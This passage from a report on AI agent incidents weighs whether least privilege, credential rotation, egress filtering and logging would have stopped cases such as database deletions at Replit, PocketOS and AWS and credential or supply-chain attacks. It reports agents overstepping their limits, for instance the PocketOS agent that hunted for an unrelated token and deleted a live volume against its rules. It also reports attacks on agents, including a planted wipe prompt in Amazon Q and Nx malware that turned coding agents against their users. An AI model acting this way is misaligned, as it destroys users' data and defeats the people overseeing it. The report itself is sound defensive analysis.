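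Successful controls appear in the record even less often, because, as Kumar and colleagues note, people seldom report controls that hold. When an agent tries to delete a live table and the database blocks it, the developer sees an error message and nobody writes an article. An incident catalogue therefore collects cases in which controls were absent or failed, and it would look much the same whether least privilege stopped half of all dangerous requests or nearly all of them.

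No catalogue records how many agents ran with and without a given safeguard, so none can show how well the safeguard works. The lack of totals also makes trends hard to interpret. ROGUE-AI has 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from January to October 2026, but companies gave agents far more work in that time and the press took more interest in agents' mistakes, so the risk per task may have gone up or down.

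A few prolific publishers can also shape a catalogue. The registry's main group contains 336 records in which a generative system acted, and 75 of them come from one security researcher's website. Realised harm makes up 24% of that group, or 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded. In ROGUE-AI, Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents and OpenAI's in 50. Wang and colleagues attribute these counts to the size and openness of the companies' user bases rather than to worse products.

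The direction of the bias varies by safeguard. Halamish and Tokarev suspect that companies seldom disclose excessive permissions or leaked secrets if they can quietly fix them before anyone notices damage. This would hide the cases that credential rotation and least privilege address. But the press quickly reports spectacular deletions, and many of those involve excessive permissions too. No simple correction would make the public record representative.

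### Surveys that link access to incidents

Surveys seem to avoid this problem, because they also reach companies that had no incident. The best-known figure comes from Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems. Teleport (2026) announced that companies whose AI systems have excessive permissions experience "4.5x more security incidents" than those that enforce least privilege. A market research firm it hired interviewed 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. An incident was reported by 76% of those whose AI systems had too much access, compared with 17% of those whose systems had only the access needed for the task.

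These percentages are shares of companies that had at least one incident, so the survey doesn't show that one group had 4.5 times as many incidents as the other. The percentages also seem to include suspected incidents. Pitts (2026) reports in *2026 Research* that 35% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% only suspected one, for a total of 59%. About 70% said that their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. If those companies had the 76% incident rate and the rest had the 17% rate, the average would be 58%, which is close to the total that includes suspected incidents and far from the 35% with confirmed ones. On the same assumption, the low-access group had about 60 companies, and about ten of them had an incident.

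The survey also isn't specifically about agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure includes compliance automation and incident detection.

Even with clean definitions, the comparison would show only a correlation. In the same survey, companies that felt confident about their AI had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the others. Pitts suggests this is because confident companies have deployed more complex agents without securing them properly, not because confidence itself causes incidents. The same explanation could apply to access, since a company that uses AI for more and riskier work will give it more permissions and will also have more occasions for something to go wrong. Hindsight may add to the effect, since a manager whose agent has just deleted something is more likely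 to describe its access as excessive.

Teleport's chief executive, Ev Kontsevoy, nevertheless draws a causal conclusion. In *The real crisis*, an SC Media column prompted by another deleted database, he writes that companies which applied least privilege "saw 4.5x fewer incidents" and calls least privilege the security measure with the highest return available. The Replit case shows there are good reasons to narrow an agent's access, but this survey can't show how much that would reduce a company's incidents.

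Its evidence on credentials is weaker still. Companies that relied heavily on long-lived passwords and keys had an incident rate of 67%, compared with 47% for those that relied on them little. Changing passwords and keys regularly protects against stolen ones, but the published results don't separate thefts from other incidents, so the gap may again reflect how much each company uses AI.

Other surveys mainly confirm that incidents are common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* covers research by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, a security company. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security company Zenity, 47% of organisations had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year, and 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. An agent can't normally exceed permissions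 that a system enforces, so many of the 53% had probably intended a limit without enforcing one. That would support the access view, but the published figure doesn't separate such cases from agents that found a way past a working control.

### The Australian 85%

Security officials made a similar claim about ordinary intrusions long before agents existed. Australia's signals intelligence agency advised government bodies on how to resist targeted attacks, which often began with a deceptive email. The Defence Signals Directorate's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2010) listed 35 measures and estimated that the first four could have prevented at least 70% of the intrusions the agency had responded to in 2009. In its 2011 edition, the Defence Signals Directorate added a figure of at least 85% for 2010. By then the four measures were:

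- updating applications promptly;
- updating operating systems promptly;
- giving administrator rights to as few users as possible;
- allowing only approved programs to run.

The estimate came from intrusions that the agency's own staff had responded to, so they knew far more about each network than anyone can learn about an agent incident from a news report. But the 2011 document doesn't give the number of intrusions or explain how analysts decided that the measures would have stopped one. The agency also didn't compare these networks with ones that already had all four measures in place. The 85% is a retrospective expert judgment, much like the verdicts on the Replit case, though based on better information.

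The claim then changed as people repeated it. In its 2012 edition, the Defence Signals Directorate wrote that at least 85% of the previous year's intrusions involved unsophisticated techniques that the four measures "would have mitigated", which is a weaker claim than "would have prevented". The Australian Signals Directorate (2014), as the agency was by then called, dropped the year and put the claim in the present tense. A notice about the Australian Signals Directorate's *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions* refers instead to 85% of intrusion techniques, which is a different quantity because one technique can appear in many intrusions. The notice gives this figure as the reason the government made the measures compulsory for its agencies.

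The number doesn't carry over to agents. Of the measures it covers, only restricting administrator rights is among the four safeguards examined here. The 2011 list ranked a firewall that limits which programs can send data out 14th. Central logging ranked 23rd and 24th, and the agency classed it as a way to detect intrusions rather than prevent them. Logging rose to 12th and 13th a year later, when the agency recommended automated, immediate analysis of the logs instead of regular analysis.

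The threat was also different. Software updates and lists of approved programs keep an outsider's code from running on a machine. An agent that deletes a database usually runs approved software with a valid password, and 62 of ROGUE-AI's 72 harmful incidents involved no outsider.

Australia's experience also shows that even a government struggles to get a full count of incidents to use as a denominator. In the 2024–25 financial year, only 35% of federal bodies reported to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) at least half of the security incidents they observed, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. ASD has also doubled its list of essential measures from four to eight, a change it made when it extended its advice beyond targeted attacks, according to iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies*.

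## Deletions and payments with no attacker

Wang and colleagues advise limiting mistakes through least privilege. This advice can be tested against a deletion or payment if a good account shows what the agent's task was and what its credentials allowed. Nobody tried to mislead the agent in any of the nine cases examined here. In three, including the one at Replit, narrower access would have blocked the harmful step. In another three it would have made no difference, because the agent damaged something it had to be able to change. The remaining three are unclear. All nine drew attention because they were striking, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

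### Deletions and an exposure that point to excessive access

#### DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. That night the agent deleted a different site he runs, the online course platform of DataTalks.Club. He described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

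The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description and lists the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had added the new website to the course platform's Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep the two apart. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and started to build it again.

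Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent instead replaced the current file with the old one. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting resources individually. Grigorev found that logical and let it continue. But the old file listed the live platform, so the command removed the live database, the network around it and the automatic backups.

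The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get faster help, he had bought a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake led to the loss of the course platform only because the agent had access to both projects. With a separate AWS account for the new website, the same command could not have deleted the platform. Least privilege would therefore have prevented the loss, and many companies already separated projects this way. The separation had to be in place before the work began. Once the duplicates were in the same account as the originals, the agent needed permission to delete only the duplicates,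 and nobody could have written that permission without first working out which resources were duplicates.

#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* attributes the failure to PocketOS allowing the agent production-level access, but the founder and the hosting company, Railway, both say the agent found a key by itself.

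In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

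In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab confirms that the token was stored on the user's machine and adds that it was account-scoped, the broadest kind Railway issues. These details are consistent with Crane's description of the token's purpose. PocketOS had left a token for its live systems where the agent could access it, but nobody had given it to the agent for this task.

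Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who is to blame for the token's powers. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him of this when he created one. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one for a single project and environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave more access than the work required. Those types differ in which projects they cover. Abdelwahab describes finer permissions only for third-party apps that a user signs in to, so Crane probably could not have made an ordinary token that worked only for domains.

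Least privilege would still have prevented the deletion. The task involved only the test system, and the agent could not have deleted the live volume if its workspace had held only a test credential. Keeping live keys out of test workspaces was common practice. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, which makes the lapse partly Railway's fault.

The agent was also at fault. Its standing instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, and it went outside its task to find a key. The agent later wrote a text listing the rules it had broken, which Crane published as a confession. Like the Replit agent's explanation, that text is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Crane's conclusion that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" does not depend on it.

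Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted with it. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters were arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the current data from off-site copies it keeps for disasters. Leib (2026) reports in ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that this took 30 minutes after Railway's chief executive connected with Crane. Crane's widely shared post describes a three-month gap in the data, which this later recovery closed.

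#### Kiro at AWS

The Financial Times and Amazon give competing accounts of an AWS outage in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers let the coding agent Kiro change a customer-facing system, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

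Amazon responded the next day that "user error", not AI, caused the outage through misconfigured access controls. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted it about the interruption. It calls the report of a second outage entirely false. A spokesperson gave the same explanation in a Reuters story carried by The Standard and described the disruption as brief. Amazon's statement does not give a duration to compare with the 13-hour figure.

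In its statement, Amazon disputes the scale of the event and the blame for it but does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. If a role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured, as Amazon says, least privilege would have prevented the outage, because a correctly configured role would not have allowed the deletion. This conclusion depends on Amazon's account. Amazon offers Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions, and it has not published what the role allowed or should have allowed.

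#### The exposure at Meta

The incident at Meta in March 2026 is harder to judge, because a person took the harmful step. The Information reports that an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the colleague followed the advice, and some engineers then had access to systems they had no permission to see. Meta told The Information that "no user data was mishandled". Meta's internal report also mentioned other issues but did not specify them.

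Limiting the agent's access to data would not have helped, because the agent never touched the data. It needed only read permission to analyse the question, and a read-only forum account would have stopped it from publishing its answer. But the engineer might have passed on the same advice, and the unspecified issues might have exposed the data anyway, so the verdict for least privilege is undetermined.

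### Mistakes with access the agent needed

#### Family photographs and cloud placeholders

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office and desktop work, to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to remove temporary Office files, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, but it deleted a folder of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* says the agent deleted more than 15,000 photos through the terminal, where commands bypass the Trash. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent said its script had deleted a folder that the agent thought was separate and empty.

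The Mac had no Time Machine backup, and iCloud had already synced the deletion. Apple support pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he used it to recover the photos. This account comes from Davidov's own posts, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records the deletion as alleged.

A Cowork user reported a second kind of loss, which Wang and colleagues include in their catalogue. To save disk space, iCloud can move a file's contents online and leave a small placeholder on the computer. While reorganising documents, the agent copied placeholders, which contained no data, and then deleted the originals. This destroyed the files, even though copying a folder and then deleting the old one is a normal way to move files.

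Least privilege would not have prevented either loss. On a Mac, the ordinary permission that lets a program move a file out of a folder also lets it delete the file. Davidov could have withheld that permission, but then the agent could not have organised anything.

#### An OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that works in its owner's accounts. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a safety director at Meta told OpenClaw only to suggest which emails to delete. When the conversation grew long, the assistant compacted its context, replacing earlier text with a shorter version so that the model could continue. The shorter version left out the instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

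If the owner wanted the assistant only to make suggestions, it needed only read access, which would have blocked every deletion. If she expected it to delete messages after she agreed, it also needed permission to delete, but not until then. Someone would have had to grant that permission partway through the job, which few people do with a personal mailbox. Wang and colleagues do not record which arrangement the owner intended, so it is undetermined whether ordinary security hygiene would have prevented the deletions.

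#### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 a stranger on X posted a sad story and asked for money from Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, the agent should have sent 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, but it got the units wrong and transferred a huge number of memecoins, tokens that people trade mostly as a joke or a bet. They value the transfer at $441,000, but the price of such a token is uncertain, and one of the press reports they cite put it at $250,000.

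The agent needed its permission to send tokens, so least privilege in its usual form would have allowed this payment. The error was in the number of tokens it sent. No bank can reverse a completed cryptocurrency transfer, so the owner could only hope that the recipient would return the money.

#### Screenshots in public repositories

Wang and colleagues also report that coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories (shared project folders) under employees' accounts. Coding agents need to upload their work to a code-hosting site such as GitHub, and attaching an image is normal when a change affects how a page looks. If the work belonged in a private repository, a token limited to that repository would have blocked the public upload, and GitHub has offered such tokens for years. If the project was public, the agent needed the access it used, and the mistake was choosing an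 internal image. Wang and colleagues do not distinguish these cases, so this verdict is also undetermined.

### Why permissions stop some mistakes and not others

Permission rules specify which accounts can take which actions on which resources. Grigorev and Crane could have left the live databases out of their agents' permissions, and the agents' requests would have failed. Where an agent needed access to both the right target and the wrong one, the rules had to allow both.

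Each of the remaining mistakes concerned a detail that such rules usually leave out. Cowork deleted the wrong folder among those it was supposed to rearrange. Lobstar Wilde sent the wrong amount. The OpenClaw assistant acted at the wrong time, if its owner did mean it to delete messages eventually.

Davidov could have written a rule letting Cowork delete only certain files, but he would first have had to go through the desktop and decide which files were rubbish, which was the work he wanted the agent to do. In the placeholder case, even a list of approved files would not have helped, because the agent was moving the right files and the harm came from a hidden fact about their contents.

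Some accidental file deletions are much easier to prevent. Cursor explained on its user forum that its agent had no sandbox on Windows, and that an error in how commands handled quotation marks could make the agent delete a whole drive instead of one folder. Cursor's staff mentioned several similar reports from the preceding weeks. A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would have protected the rest of the drive. Such a sandbox can prevent a mistaken deletion only if the files are outside the area the agent needs.

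Wang and colleagues attribute the DataTalks.Club deletion to a wrong target. Their definition of that cause also includes wrong amounts and units, as in the Lobstar Wilde transfer. Of these two incidents, least privilege would have stopped only the deletion.

The argument for agent-specific engineering covers these cases as well as prompt injection, since CoSAI's proposal to tie permissions to both conditions and resources would apply here too. But some of the remedies for these mistakes are old.

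### Spending caps, delayed deletion, backups and approval

#### Spending caps

A spending cap blocks any payment that exceeds a set amount or would take the day's total over a set limit. Banks and card companies have offered such caps for decades, so a company that gives an agent a payment card can use an ordinary control. A basic cryptocurrency wallet has no cap and sends whatever its key authorises. The owner has to set up a wallet that enforces limits or keep only a small balance within the agent's reach.

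A cap on each payment works well against unit errors, which tend to make amounts wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands. It would have blocked the Lobstar Wilde transfer while still allowing normal gifts. The cap has to be set in the right unit, or the same confusion could defeat it. It does not stop a payment of the usual size to the wrong person, and an agent that repeats a small mistake can still lose a lot unless there is also a daily limit.

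Some security engineers would count a cap as least privilege, since a tipping agent doesn't need access to $441,000. The verdict on Lobstar Wilde would then be "prevented", or "reduced" if the owner had just kept a smaller balance in the wallet instead. This report treats caps as a separate measure because a permission ordinarily allows or forbids a kind of action without limiting the amount.

#### Delayed deletion

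With delayed deletion, a system hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. This is ordinary practice for personal files. iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, and Microsoft's OneDrive keeps them for up to 93 days, according to the University of Waterloo's *Files deleted from OneDrive cloud*.

Protection against deletion often covers only the route that people use. Railway's website already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface that PocketOS's agent used erased volumes immediately. Davidov's Mac had a Trash folder, but the agent's terminal command bypassed it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. This change takes little work and does not depend on an agent's judgement or a person's attention at the moment of deletion.

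Someone still has to notice the deletion in time and know where to look for the data. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty of time. Davidov did not know about the iCloud feature until Apple's staff mentioned it.

Grigorev adopted a related measure, deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete a database until someone turns the protection off. It would probably have stopped the destroy command. Grigorev notes that anyone can remove it with an explicit command, so it protects better against accidents than against an agent that keeps trying to finish a clean-up and has permission to change the setting.

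#### Backups

Backups are the most ordinary of these measures. Grigorev and Crane both believed they had them, but each deletion also removed the backups. AWS deleted Grigorev's automatic snapshots along with the database because the request was to delete everything. Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but Crane learned this only after the deletion.

Both men got their data back from provider-held copies that they could not access themselves. Other customers may not get theirs back. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, a customer posting as shkumbin asked Railway to restore a deleted project, and the company replied that it does not recover data lost through users' own actions.

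Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, which is standard advice. Every night, an automated job also builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. Most small organisations do not test restores every night, but without some test an owner cannot know whether a backup is usable.

Backups do not help with every kind of harm. They cannot return a cryptocurrency payment or make a published screenshot private again.

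#### Approval

Many companies routinely peer-review changes to live systems, and Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage. Approving an agent's individual actions is not yet ordinary practice.

Approval failed in two ways in these cases. Grigorev was watching when the agent announced the destroy command, but he had no list of what it would delete, and he let it run because the explanation sounded right. The OpenClaw owner had also required approval, but only through an instruction to the model, which was lost when the conversation got too long. Approval is more dependable when software outside the model enforces it and shows the person what the action will actually affect, such as the live database, by name.

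Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions is to make the user type the volume's name, but an agent can do that too. A message to the owner's phone would work better, as long as the agent can't read the phone's messages.

### The reply that people hold the same access

Amazon says the misconfigured role could have caused the same outage with any developer tool or a person working by hand. Many engineers have broad access to live systems, and they sometimes delete the wrong thing too. If agents were normally given their users' access, narrower access was not ordinary hygiene, and some of the "prevented" verdicts overstate what hygiene would have prevented.

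The reply is right about the mechanism, since a database carries out the same command whoever sends it. But companies usually give an automated program its own account with limited permissions. They give engineers broader access because engineers understand what the systems are for and work under procedures such as peer approval. An agent that runs under an engineer's account gets that broader access too. According to the Financial Times, an agent at AWS got it without the second approval that an engineer would normally need.

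Abdelwahab gives further reasons not to treat agents and people alike. Agents act faster and take more steps, and their interpretation of the task can drift. A person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, whereas an agent often carries on and can make things worse. Railway has an interest in this argument because its interface carried out the PocketOS deletion, but the case supports the argument. An engineer with a credential problem in a test system would be unlikely to take a key from an unrelated file and use it to delete a storage volume.

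Amazon has begun to treat AI-assisted work differently. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note from the company's retail business attributed a series of outages partly to new uses of generative AI that did not yet have established safeguards. Those outages were separate from the Kiro case, but Amazon would have had little reason to single out AI if it saw it as just another developer tool.

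Nobody has published a fair comparison of how often agents and people make destructive mistakes on the same work, so the argument cannot rest on error rates. Even at the same error rate, an agent that takes many more actions than a person will make more mistakes in total. Limiting agents to the access people have would also be an improvement at many companies, since most respondents to Teleport's survey said their AI systems had more.

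The reply is more persuasive for mistakes that least privilege cannot stop. People also misread units and delete the wrong folder, and organisations long ago responded with payment limits, recycle bins and second signatures. Those measures also protect against an agent's mistakes if they cover the interfaces agents use.

### Verdicts

The other three safeguards would have done little in these cases. Credential rotation might have helped at PocketOS, since the long-lived token would have been useless if it had expired after the domain work, but neither company has said how old the token was. Egress filtering would not have blocked any of the harmful steps, because they took place inside one system or went to an address that the agent needed for its normal work.

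Most of the deletions, and the payment, finished too quickly for an alert to stop them. Alerts after the first few deletions might have saved some of the OpenClaw owner's emails, but personal mailboxes don't normally send such alerts. Exposures last longer, so logging could have shortened the ones at Meta and on GitHub. Public reports do not explain how Meta discovered its exposure or whether the employers could monitor the accounts that published the screenshots.

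| Case | Least privilege | Credential rotation | Egress filtering | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Detected only |
| DataTalks.Club | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Detected only |
| PocketOS | Prevented | Undetermined | Not prevented | Detected only |
| Kiro at AWS | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Detected only |
| Meta exposure | Undetermined | Not prevented | Not prevented | Undetermined |
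| Cowork, photographs | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Detected only |
| Cowork, placeholders | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Detected only |
| OpenClaw inbox | Undetermined | Not prevented | Not prevented | Detected only |
| Lobstar Wilde | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Detected only |
| Published screenshots | Undetermined | Not prevented | Not prevented | Undetermined |

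## Stolen credentials and malicious add-ons

Credential rotation made little difference to the deletions and payments because none involved theft, so theft cases are a fairer test of it. In each of the six cases here, an outsider stole a key or planted code in a component that agents or their developers use.

In the METR, Nx and postmark-mcp cases, an agent did something that served the attacker. No agent acted in the Salesloft Drift, Amazon Q and LiteLLM cases, so they are not agent incidents as this report uses the term. Writers on agent security still cite such events as evidence about agents. For example, *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites LiteLLM. Kumar and colleagues separate the 380 of their 487 records in which the AI system acted from the 69 in which it was only the target. Actual harm occurred in 33% of the first group and 42% of the second.

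### How rotation limits a stolen key

A long-lived key works until someone replaces it, which may take years. A short-lived token expires by itself, often within an hour, so the program using it has to keep fetching new ones. Many services therefore also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the program exchanges for new short-lived tokens. A thief who steals both can use the refresh token to keep getting new tokens after the short-lived one expires. In an emergency, the issuer can revoke a credential so that it stops working immediately, but someone must first suspect a theft.

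Replacing keys more often reduces the chance that a stolen key still works. Suppose an owner replaces a key at fixed intervals of length L, and a leak is equally likely at any point in an interval. A thief who first tries the key a time d after the leak succeeds with probability 1 − d/L if d is shorter than L, and otherwise fails.

| Thief's delay | Replaced every 90 days | Replaced every 7 days | Replaced every hour |
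|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 99.99% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 1 day | 98.9% | 86% | 0% |
| 30 days | 67% | 0% | 0% |

If keys expire after one hour instead of 90 days, a leaked key keeps working for an average of 30 minutes instead of 45 days. That stops a thief who collects keys and returns the next day to use them, but not a program that tries each key within a minute.

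The calculation is too optimistic in two common situations. An agent may receive a new one-hour token at the start of a task and leak it immediately, which gives the thief nearly the full hour to use it. Or the thief may still have access to where the owner stores the keys, and can take each replacement.

### Keys stolen from agent products

#### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a website chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Drift stored the tokens for those connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a thief used these tokens to export data from many companies between 8 and 18 August 2025. The chatbot played no part in the attack. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than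 700 potentially affected organisations.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by the security company Mandiant, which found that the intruder had entered Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier, between March and June. The intruder later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens from there.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company among the victims, published a timeline of the theft. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August, studied it for several hours on 14 August, and exported the text of its support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August.

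Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for such connections weekly. About four and a half days passed between the first login and the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had a 65% chance of falling between them, compared with 5% for a 90-day schedule. These figures assume that the thief could not also have taken the new token from Drift, which may be wrong because Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September. A thief who expected the token to expire could also have exported the data on the first day.

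Replacing keys was more useful against the thief's next step. Larsen and colleagues believe the thief mainly wanted to find more credentials in the stolen data. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens there, which customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them.

Narrower access would also have reduced the loss. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which hardly requires access to every past support case. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of IP addresses, and the thief logged in to Cloudflare's system from other addresses. If Salesforce had accepted the token only from Drift's addresses, those logins would have failed, although an intruder inside Drift's cloud might have found a way to send requests from there.

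#### METR's API key

METR (2026) describes a theft in March 2026 in which an agent did take part. One of METR's researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server and controlled them through a web dashboard behind a Google login. The researcher had built the dashboard largely with AI, and a bug in it silently turned off the login, so for several days anyone on the internet could use the dashboard.

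An attacker found the dashboard and asked an agent for the key it used to call its language model, and the agent provided it. The attacker also set up a separate way to log in to the server, then used the key for three weeks. The credits would have cost about $600,000, but the model developer had given them to METR for free.

The key was so new when the agent disclosed it that it would have met any age limit. A 90-day replacement schedule would have had only a 23% chance of replacing it during the three weeks, and even then the attacker could have read the new key on the same server. METR ended the misuse by replacing the key once it found the theft, and it has since shortened how long its credentials stay valid.

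Least privilege was already in place and limited the damage. The researcher had no access to confidential data or unreleased models, and the key worked only for public models. But the provider offered no way to cap spending on this kind of key, so it still allowed unlimited use of those models.

Three weeks was long enough for an alert to help. METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and spurious errors from large evaluations, and the usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding rate limits. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. The theft would not have happened if the login had failed closed, meaning that a fault locked everyone out instead of letting everyone in. Failing closed is also ordinary security practice, but it is not one of the four safeguards.

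An agent can also work without holding a key. Kodathala's design includes a credential broker, a separate service that stores the keys and supplies one only after approving a request. The agent refers to the key by name and never sees it. With a broker, an attacker who got into METR's dashboard could still have used the agents there, but could not have taken the key and kept it for three weeks. The broker protects only requests that go through it. In Kodathala's tests, agents that still had their built-in tools used those and never consulted the outside service.

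### Components with planted code

#### Amazon Q

In July 2025 an outsider added code to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that the code included a prompt meant to wipe data and that the extension had nearly one million installations.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a GitHub token with inappropriately broad permissions. Amazon's build service, which turns source code into a finished product, held this token in memory while it processed changes that outsiders had proposed. The token let the attacker alter the source code, and the next official release automatically included the change.

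AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing. According to the more precise account in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, a vulnerability database entry, the code ran when a user opened the extension, but the attacker's error prevented it from calling the agent. The agent therefore never received the instruction, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

A token that could only read the source code would have stopped the attack earlier. AWS (2025) advises customers to remove write permission from such tokens unless it is absolutely necessary. Rotating the token would not have helped, because the build service needed a working token and exposed whichever one it held. AWS replaced this token at once, but *CodeBreach*, by the security company Wiz, later showed that attackers could hijack other AWS code repositories through the same build service. AWS (2026) responded by replacing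 more credentials, and it addressed the cause by better protecting credentials in a build's memory.

#### Nx

Nx is a software build tool with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of it that stayed available for four hours. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, a flaw in an automated check let the attacker run commands in Nx's code repository. The check had permission to change the repository, and the attacker used that permission to reach the token for publishing Nx releases.

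The malicious versions searched users' computers for sensitive data and posted what they found in public GitHub repositories. Their script also tried to use the victims' own coding agents to search for files. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* names Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q. The script could also steal tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets without an agent, so much of the theft did not depend on one.

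Least privilege would have prevented the release. GitHub had given automated checks in new repositories read-only permission by default since February 2023, but Nx's repository was older and kept the broader setting. Read-only permission would have stopped the attacker from using the flaw to reach the publishing token in this way.

Nx no longer stores a publishing token. Instead, its build system authenticates to npm, the public store for JavaScript packages, at each release. That change alone would probably not have stopped this attacker, who could start the release process from inside the repository, so Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

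Rotating GitHub tokens could still have protected some victims from a second attack. On 28 and 29 August, an attacker used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public, but anyone who had already replaced their tokens avoided this. Egress filtering would have achieved little, because the stolen data went to GitHub, which developers need every day.

#### postmark-mcp

In September 2025, the email delivery service Postmark warned about postmark-mcp, an npm package passed off as Postmark's own tool for letting agents send email. According to Postmark, the impersonator published 15 clean versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied every email to an outside server.

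The agent did send the emails here, but it had no opportunity to behave better, because the package added the hidden recipient after the agent made its request. Koi, the security company that found the code, points out that the agent saw only a working email tool. Software that checks an agent's requests before they reach the tool would also have missed the hidden recipient, because the package had not yet added it.

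None of the four safeguards would have prevented the copying. The tool needed permission to send mail and a working key for the mail service. The copies went out as ordinary emails through that service, so a network filter would have allowed them. The mail logs would have shown the extra address, but companies routinely email new outside addresses, so few would have set an alert for them.

Nobody knows how much mail the attacker received. Koi, which sells a product to block such packages, estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations, based on 1,500 downloads a week and guesses for the other figures. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, and some users may have downloaded it several times.

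#### LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a software library included in many agent frameworks, gives programs a common way to call models from different companies. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two versions of it containing a program that stole credentials. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public store for Python packages, traces them to a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner.

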